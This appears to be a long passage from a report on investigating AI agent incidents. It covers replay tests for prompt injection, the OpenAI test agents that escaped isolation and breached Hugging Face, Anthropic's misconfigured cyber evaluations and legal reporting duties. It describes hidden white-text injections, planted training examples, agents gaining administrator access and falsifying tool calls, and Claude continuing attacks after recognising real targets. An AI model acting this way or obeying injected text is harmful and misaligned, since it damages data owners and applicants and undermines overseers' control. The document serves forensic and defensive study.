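Investigators start with the logs because the system recorded them during the incident and because they can settle some questions without a theory of the model. If the logs show that the file server released the files to an employee's laptop, the investigator does not need to explain the agent's behavior. The investigator can also rule out an outside instruction as the cause if the complete trace contains no outside text.

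A trace may show that an agent read an attachment asking for customer files, opened forty files and sent them. That order of events does not show that the agent acted because of the attachment, and the agent's stated reasoning cannot settle the question. A replay can test the attachment's influence directly and requires only the ability to run the model.

The investigator needs model-level evidence when the inputs do not explain the agent's behaviour. One sign is that the transfers recur in replays no matter which suspicious item the investigator removes. Another is that the agent's behaviour changed on a day when the lender changed nothing. The investigator also needs model-level evidence if someone may have tampered with the model, for example because an unknown account had access to where the lender stores it.

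Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm, which has the logs and the document store, finds that the suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the assistant's safety checks ran as configured, so it can reach only a medium-confidence conclusion. The developer, which has the weights and training data, traces the behaviour to examples someone planted in the model's later training. A regulator who sees only the outputs can show that the assistant behaves badly, but not whether the fault lies in the model or in what it reads.

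The simplest check for tampering is to compare a hash of the running model's file with the hash of the approved version. If they differ, someone changed the file, though the change may be unrelated to the incident. If they match, nobody has altered the model since its approval, but an attacker could have corrupted its training before that. Developers can then compare the weights with those of an earlier version, probe the model's internal activity, or estimate which training examples influenced the behaviour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results as indicators rather than automatic proof, because these methods are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce in large models.

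A lender that rents its model cannot do any of this itself. It needs the supplier to confirm which version answered its requests, and outsiders do not yet have a standard way to verify that confirmation.

### A replay test with 400 runs

Suppose the investigator suspects that a document attached to a customer's e-mail led the agent to transfer files without authorisation. They restore the agent to the moment before it opened the document and replace the real mail and file systems with stand-ins, so that no more files leave the company. They then run the agent 200 times with the document and 200 times without it, changing nothing else. The agent makes the unauthorised transfer in 58 of the runs with the document and in none of the runs without it.

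The rate with the document is 58 / 200 = 29%, and allowing for chance the true rate is probably between 23% and 35%. The rate without it may not be exactly zero. The highest rate p that would still produce 200 clean runs one time in twenty satisfies

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 1.5%. This is the 95% upper bound.

The document therefore raised the chance of a transfer from at most about 1.5% to about 29%. If the document had made no difference, the chance of all 58 transfers happening in runs that included it would be less than one in 10¹⁷.

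The test also supports a conclusion about the original incident. In 1,000 runs, the investigator would expect about 290 transfers with the document and at most about 15 without it. So at least 275 of the 290 transfers, or about 95%, would not have happened without the document. If the replays resemble the original run, the document very probably caused the transfer that night. That probability is well above the civil court standard of "more likely than not".

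The test does not show who wrote the document or what they intended. It also does not show which part of the document mattered, but the investigator can check that by adding 200 runs in which harmless text of the same length replaces the suspicious paragraph. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) includes this kind of placebo among four ways of altering what an agent has seen. Another keeps the words but changes their apparent source, which could show whether the agent obeyed because the text seemed to come from a manager.

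Another 200 runs could include the document but restore the agent's access settings from the week before. If the transfers stop, the wider access was also a cause, and the one the lender can most easily remove.

### What would weaken the result

Small tests can be misleading because the model's outputs are random. If the incident recurs in 29% of replays that include the document, there is still an 18% chance (0.71⁵) that it won't recur in any of five such replays, so an investigator who stopped there could wrongly rule out the document as a cause.

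They also make the original run a poor standard of comparison. Suppose the investigator keeps the suspicious document and sees about 58 transfers in 200 replays, or 29%, both with and without a harmless newsletter. Because the transfer happened in the one original run, comparing the replays without the newsletter to that run would make removing it seem to cut the rate from 100% to 29%. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, proves that this error can be systematic. In a simple four-step agent, a step with no influence gets exactly the same score as the decisive step if the analyst compares fresh replays with the original run. The investigator should instead compare replays without the newsletter to replays with it.

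An alternative is to reuse the random draws of the original run, so that only the suspected step changes. Mahale shows that a decisive step can then appear to have no effect. In the example, the outcome is half the value a that the agent retrieves plus half the value that a later tool call uses, and each value is 0 or 1. The tool call usually copies a, but in one run in ten it reverses it. In such a run the outcome is

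½a + ½(1 − a) = ½,

whatever the agent retrieved. Changing the retrieval has no effect in that run, though it would in the other nine. A zero from one replayed run therefore does not clear the step.

Even a careful copy of the agent's state may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested their own snapshot software on 24 saved states of an agent that ran on fixed rules instead of a language model and whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot with the same random seed agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they differed from the original continuation in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when the failure rate was 20%. The snapshot had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original continuation.

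Replays can therefore agree with each other without matching the incident. The lender's investigator should first replay the recorded steps unchanged and check the results against the original log. An exact match may be impossible with a rented model, because its output can depend on how the supplier's servers group requests. In that case, the investigator has to compare rates over many runs, as in the test above.

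A changed model version is a more serious problem. If the supplier has updated the model, 58 transfers in 200 runs show how the new version responds to the document, but the old version may have responded differently. If the new version never sends the files, the document could still have caused the original transfer, because the update may have fixed the weakness.

Missing context can also make replays misleading in either direction. The document may have triggered the transfer only in combination with a note in the agent's memory that nobody saved. Replays without the note would then show no transfer, and the document would look harmless. Or the note may have prompted the original transfer by itself, and the document would look responsible because it can also trigger one.

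The investigator also has to restart the replay from before the agent read the document. If the agent had already changed a customer's record because of the document, deleting the document but keeping the changed record would leave part of the document's influence in place.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion into its systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Its investigators used AI agents to turn a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions into a timeline. They concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, and they found the weakness it had used to get in. They did not know which model powered the agents, and another company held the records of why the agents had acted as they did.

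That company was OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and agents had got out. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several early signals. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to a test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal server. They took the server offline and preserved its storage, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise the significance of the agents exchanging messages. Testing resumed two days later.

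Another alert, on 19 July, led OpenAI to investigate further. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. These matches linked the two investigations, and staff could find them without explaining a model.

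It was harder to establish why the agents did it. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. They concluded that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, and that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the software that scored their test worked.

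The records had several gaps:

- The transcripts had no time stamps for individual actions. METR reconstructed approximate times and checked its method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI.
- Most transcripts were missing a little activity. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors and estimated that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.
- More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. METR found only small, obvious experiments, but could not rule out successful tampering elsewhere.
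- The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away.

Because of the last gap, METR could not replay the incident on that model to test what had caused it. Its account of the agents' motives is based on what they wrote and did. This is better evidence than one agent's stated reasoning, because the messages and actions of hundreds of agents fit together, but it is not a causal test. METR also relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and these made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, including overlooking a large amount of data. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

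### Two investigations at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, across three separate incidents, models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest incident was in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions. Without the stored transcripts, the intrusions might never have been discovered.

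Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model fails to pursue the goals its developers intended.

The misconfiguration is well established, since anyone with access to the test setup can check whether it had an internet connection. The claim that Claude attacked because it believed everything was simulated is less certain, because it depends largely on Claude's stated reasoning. In all four runs of the most serious incident, Claude eventually recognised that the target was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them. Anthropic says that telling Claude about the internet connection might have changed its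 behaviour. A replay with corrected instructions could test this, but Anthropic does not report running one. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR when it published its account.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes an earlier case of misuse by users, in which attackers used Claude against roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping the operation through the accounts involved. The attackers had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm and had split the work into innocent-looking tasks. A record of individual commands might not have shown the attack's purpose, which became visible only when investigators examined the tasks and accounts together. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high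 confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report included few technical details that outsiders could use to check the attribution.

### Reporting before the cause is known

The law may require a report within hours or days, well before an investigator could complete a replay test. Which laws apply depends on who is reporting and what harm occurred, and one incident can fall under several. In the European Union, the NIS2 Directive covers important organisations in sectors such as energy and health, the DORA regulation covers banks and many other financial firms, and the GDPR covers leaks of personal data. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers of digital products have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. California and New York have laws for developers of frontier models,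 the most advanced general-purpose AI models.

| Law | Who reports | First report due | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Within 15 days of becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A complete report, if the first was incomplete |
| NIS2 | Essential and important organisations | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident | A fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report a month after that notification |
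| DORA | Banks and many other financial firms | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware | An update within 72 hours of the first report, and a final report within a month of the update |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | A fuller notification within 72 hours, then a final report |
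| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the personal data | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Missing information, in stages |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional amendments |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred | Further information as the state requires |

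The lender's clearest duty comes from the GDPR, because the agent sent out customers' personal data. If the lender is a bank and the incident counts as major, DORA also applies. Article 73 of the AI Act does not apply, because the agent is not a high-risk system.

Article 73 probably has little effect yet. Pustozerova and colleagues note that it has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet, which also limits the right to an explanation. Once those rules apply, a provider must report an incident when it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, even to repair it.

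Under the code of practice, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident to the AI Office; the limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is 5 days. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. California's law is narrower because it covers only incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk.

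None of these laws requires a proven cause in the first report. The first NIS2 warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The fuller notification adds an initial assessment of severity and impact. A GDPR notification describes the breach, the approximate numbers of people and records if possible, the likely consequences, the organisation's response and a contact person. California requires the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

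In its first report, the lender could say that its agent sent forty customer files to one outside address at 02:15, and name the kinds of data in them. It could add that it has withdrawn the agent's access and preserved its records, that it suspects an instruction in an e-mail but has not ruled out a misconfiguration, and that it will send an update on a given date. It should leave out the customers' data, any working credentials and the full text of the malicious instruction. Pustozerova and colleagues' experts warned that reports can leak sensitive data and that attackers may target the reporting systems themselves.

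Hugging Face's first disclosure separated known facts from open questions. The company said that intruders had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. It was still assessing whether the intruders had reached customers' data. It said it did not know which model had powered the attack, but suggested that it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents behind the attack were its own, running in an internal test.

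## Serving several purposes from the same evidence

The forty leaked files matter mainly to the lender's investigators and the data protection authority. An attack on a lending decision also matters to the refused customer and the bank supervisor, and all four need evidence about the same few minutes of the agent's work.

### A refusal based on a planted figure

Suppose the lender now lets its agent process loan applications. The agent reads each applicant's documents, enters the figures into the points table and sends out the decision. One applicant earns €40,000, has missed no payments and spends €8,000 a year, or 20% of her income, on existing debts. She should score

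500 + 40 − 40 = 500,

which is above the cut-off of 480.

She had merged her bank statements into one PDF with a free online tool. The tool's owner earns commission from a more expensive lender, and the tool adds a line of white text on a white background that gives her yearly debt payments as €18,000. A person reading the page would not see the line, but the agent read it and entered 45% instead of 20%. Her score became

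500 + 40 − 90 = 450,

and the agent refused the loan. Its letter gave the reason as "debt payments too high in relation to income".

That reason may be inaccurate under Regulation B. The lender could argue that the points table scored debt payments and that they caused the refusal. But under Guda and colleagues' stricter reading of the rule, the planted figure makes the notice inaccurate. A letter that cited her income instead would be harder to defend. The lender's software might produce one if it took its reasons from the main customer file, which still has the correct 20%.

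Guda and colleagues describe an audit check that compares the factors behind a decision with those the lender's policy calls for. They acknowledge that the check misses planted values when the decision is still consistent with the policy. It would miss this one, because the lender's rules refuse an applicant with her income and a debt ratio of 45%. The lender could have caught the figure by comparing it with a credit bureau's record or with the text visible in an image of the page.

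### What each party needs

The applicant needs to know which figure the lender used and where it came from. An American notice doesn't have to include the figure, so she might conclude that she owes too much. A European letter that listed €18,000 would probably prompt her to complain, and her complaint might be the lender's first sign of the attack. She would then need a new decision based on the correct figure, and a letter that replaces the first.

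The supervisor needs to know how many people the weakness affected and whether the lender's controls should have caught it. Suppose the lender searches its files for the hidden line and finds it in 60 applications, 41 of which the agent refused. With the correct figures, 26 of the 41 would have passed. The other 15 would still have failed, but their letters may give the wrong reason. From December 2027, the lender may also have to suspend the agent and inform the authority. Article 26 of the AI Act requires this of deployers if they have reason to think that using a high-risk system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

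To replay the run without the hidden line, the security team needs the PDF as it arrived, the text the agent extracted from it, the model version and the agent's tool calls. The GDPR's 72-hour limit for the first report may apply even though no data left the lender, because the regulation's definition of a personal data breach includes the unlawful alteration of data.

All of them rely on the same case number, original document, extracted figure, calculation, model version and letter. If each had a separate copy, the lender could correct the figure in one and leave it wrong in the others.

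### How long to keep the evidence

A lender that keeps its records for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, will have nothing to investigate if an applicant complains after eight. Regulation B requires American lenders to keep consumer applications, and the information used to evaluate them, for 25 months. The GDPR, however, allows a company to keep identifiable personal data only for as long as its purpose requires.

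In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, issued guidance on AI agents. It treats logs as a safeguard because they make audits possible, and as a risk because they can enable "hyper-surveillance" of users, according to PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI*. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* notes that people's rights to see, correct or erase their data can extend to logs. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* adds that a company must be able to find the prompts that contain a person's data.

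The AEPD recommends limiting logs, pseudonymising records and setting retention periods (Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*). A European lender could, for example, keep full documents for two years after a refusal but only six months after an approval, and suspend deletion for any case under investigation. Deleting documents after six months can destroy evidence of an attack, because some attackers plant text to get a loan approved, and the lender may not suspect anything until the borrower stops paying nine months later.

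Pseudonymising replaces names and other identifying details with codes and stores the key separately. Guda and colleagues' system pseudonymised all data before passing it to the language model, which then had too little information to handle the unusual cases. A lender that destroys the key too early also can't tell which 26 applicants it should write to.

A lender can delete a document without breaking a hash-chained log, as long as the chain contains the document's hash and not the document itself. But the hash of a short value can reveal that value even after the lender deletes it, because anyone could hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which result matches the stored hash of a debt ratio. To prevent this, the lender can add a long random string to the value before hashing it, store the string with the value, and delete both together.

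### Reasons that help fraudsters

Detailed reasons can show a dishonest applicant what to fake. If the lender explains that an applicant with an income of €40,000 and no missed payments would pass with debt payments at 30% of income, a fraudster knows to doctor a bank statement to show debt payments of €12,000 a year.

Exact scores reveal even more. The points table contains four numbers that an outsider doesn't know: the starting score and the points for income, missed payments and debt. A group that sent in four suitably different applications could work out all four numbers from the scores in the reply letters. Leaving out the scores would make this harder, but it would also prevent honest applicants from checking the arithmetic.

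Verifying the inputs is a better remedy. If the lender gets debt figures from a credit bureau, knowing the threshold does not help someone with a forged statement, but it still helps an honest applicant, who can repay a loan to meet it. Verification costs money and takes time, and bureaus make mistakes. But checking the figures this way lets the lender explain its credit rules fully and keep secret only the signs it uses to spot forgeries.

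If a forgery check causes a refusal, the stated reason must still be true. Regulation B's sample form includes "unable to verify income", which is accurate if the lender could not verify it and doesn't reveal how the lender detected the forgery. The applicant with the white text would also fail such a check, although she did not know the text was there. The lender should at least tell her which document failed, because otherwise she cannot clear her name.

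As Guda and colleagues note, the AI Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that only detect fraud. The right to an explanation in Article 86 therefore does not cover them. The GDPR can still apply to an automated refusal based on such a system. EU and US law generally forbid a lender from telling a customer that it has reported them on suspicion of money laundering.

### Investigation reports and legal privilege

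Legal privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, and US law gives similar protection to material prepared for a lawsuit. If the lender's lawyers commission the investigation into the hidden text, the lender may try to keep the report from the supervisor and from any of the 26 applicants who sue.

Courts do not always allow this. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give customers a security firm's report on its 2019 data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Privilege also does not cover the underlying facts, so the lender could not withhold the original PDF or the agent's ordinary logs just by sending them to a lawyer. It is less certain whether the lender could withhold the results of a replay test that its lawyers ordered.

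The lender can reduce the conflict by having its security team write a factual report that any authority may read, while its lawyers assess liability in a separate document. This costs more, and opponents in court can use the factual report. American banks have some extra protection, because federal law lets them give a privileged document to their supervisor without losing the privilege against others.

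### Evidence the supplier holds

The lender may not have all the evidence it would need to share. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), Jankov and Piernot describe AI-assisted decisions as chains of models, data sources, software and human interventions, which different organisations often control. Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, retrieved documents, settings or thresholds that shaped the result. In the applicant's case, the lender might know only that it sent a PDF and received the figure 18,000.

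*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) identifies a matching gap in the law. A company that uses a model over an online interface typically cannot see the supplier's logs. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate serious incidents, but it places no separate duty on suppliers to help, so any such duty has to come from Article 25(4).

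That provision, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. It leaves much of the lender's problem unsolved:

- It protects providers, so a lender that only deploys a system it bought cannot rely on it.
- It covers compliance with the AI Act, so a supplier could refuse to provide evidence that the lender needs only for an explanation under the GDPR.
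- For credit scoring, it does not apply until December 2027.

Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Each supplier would then get what it needs from its own suppliers. This is more practical than asking the lender to sign agreements with companies it doesn't know, but a single weak contract can keep the lender from getting what it needs. The research centre that published Schnurr's paper had support or input from Microsoft and Apple, among others, which have an interest in narrow duties, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions.

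The lender may not know which companies are in the chain. IAPP's *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts* reports on a review of 2,400 business software providers that advertise AI features. The review found that 63.6% of third-party vendors did not disclose that another AI provider also processed the data.

The lender's contract should therefore secure:

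- the model version and settings with every response
- the supplier's records of a case for as long as the lender may have to answer for it
- a freeze on deletion within hours of a request
- advance notice before the supplier changes or retires a version, with access to the old one in the meantime
- warnings about new weaknesses, since the lender cannot ask about an attack it has not heard of
- permission to give evidence to authorities and courts
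- the same terms from the supplier's own suppliers

SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) includes model terms on third-party suppliers and on suspending a service, but it predates the 2026 amendments.

Suppliers will want to protect their secrets. Schnurr suggests publishing general information, sharing test results under confidentiality agreements, and giving the most sensitive material only to an authority or a trusted third party. For example, an independent laboratory could confirm that a supplier's PDF reader passes on invisible text without telling every customer how to exploit it, though the lender would then have to trust the laboratory.

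A small lender may be unable to negotiate any of this with a large supplier. It could instead run a model whose parameters it can download and keep, but it would have to pay for the computers and staff, and the model may perform worse.

The lender also needs its own records, even with a good contract. Sharma writes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, which draws on assessments of about a dozen organisations, that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot show that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The lender can test its own records by choosing an old refusal at random and trying to assemble the file.

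### One record with several views

The lender can store each fact once, under the case number, and produce a different view of the record for each audience.

| Item | Applicant | Supervisor | Security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PDF | Yes | On request | Yes, with the hidden text extracted |
| Debt figure and its source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score and counterfactual | In plain words | With the full points table | Only if relevant |
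| Model version and settings | No | Yes | Yes |
| The attack | That hidden text changed her figure | How it worked and which controls failed | Full technical details |
| Other affected cases | No | Numbers and outcomes | Case numbers and documents |
| Access and permission history | No | Summary | Yes |
| Lawyers' advice | No | Only if the lender agrees | No |

Labels like those that help settle legal findings can also determine which views include each entry. The lender should record who opens each view, because a record this complete is worth stealing.

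Corrections should be new entries that leave the old ones in place. The record should contain both the 45% and the 20%, with the date of the correction and the name of the person who made it. The lender needs the 45% figure to explain the refusal and the 20% figure to reassess the applicant.

An error in a shared record also appears in every view drawn from it. Before the correction, all of the views would contain the same 45%, so their agreement would not be evidence that the figure was right. The lender still needs evidence from outside the record, such as the credit bureau's figure or the mail server's copy of the PDF.

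A single record may not always serve both the AI Act and the GDPR well. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, notes that the AI Act is a product safety law while the GDPR protects individual rights, and finds some tension between them. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, reported in June 2026 that joint guidelines from the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board might let companies put the impact assessments required by the two laws in one document.

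### Explanations that need the old model

Some evidence does not exist until someone runs the model. The lender can keep an old points table indefinitely and recalculate a score from it years later, but it can't do the same with a rented language model. Jankov and Piernot warn that hosted models get updated or replaced.

Explaining an old decision with current rules can give the wrong answer. Suppose a lender refuses someone in March who earns €40,000, has missed no payments and spends 35% of her income on debts. In the summer, the lender raises its cut-off score from 480 to 490. Under the March rules, she would have passed if she had spent 30% of her income on debts. If she asks for an explanation in October and the lender uses the new rules, it will tell her that she needed to spend 25%.

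The lender can compute the explanations it expects to need later when it makes each decision. If a language model makes the decisions, testing two possible reasons for a refusal could take 60 runs. At 2 cents a run, this would cost €1.20 per refusal, or €24,000 a year for 20,000 refusals. Testing only the 2% of refusals that lead to a complaint would cost €480, but the lender could do this only while the supplier still offered the version of the model that made those decisions.

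Computing explanations in advance does not help the security team, because nobody knew in March that there was a hidden line to remove. The team needs access to the old version itself. When a supplier announces a retirement date, the lender should list its open complaints and investigations and run the tests these require before that date.

If the old version is no longer available, nobody can measure how often it would have copied the planted figure. The lender can still show that €18,000 appears in the PDF only in the hidden line, and a loan officer can decide the application again using the correct figure.
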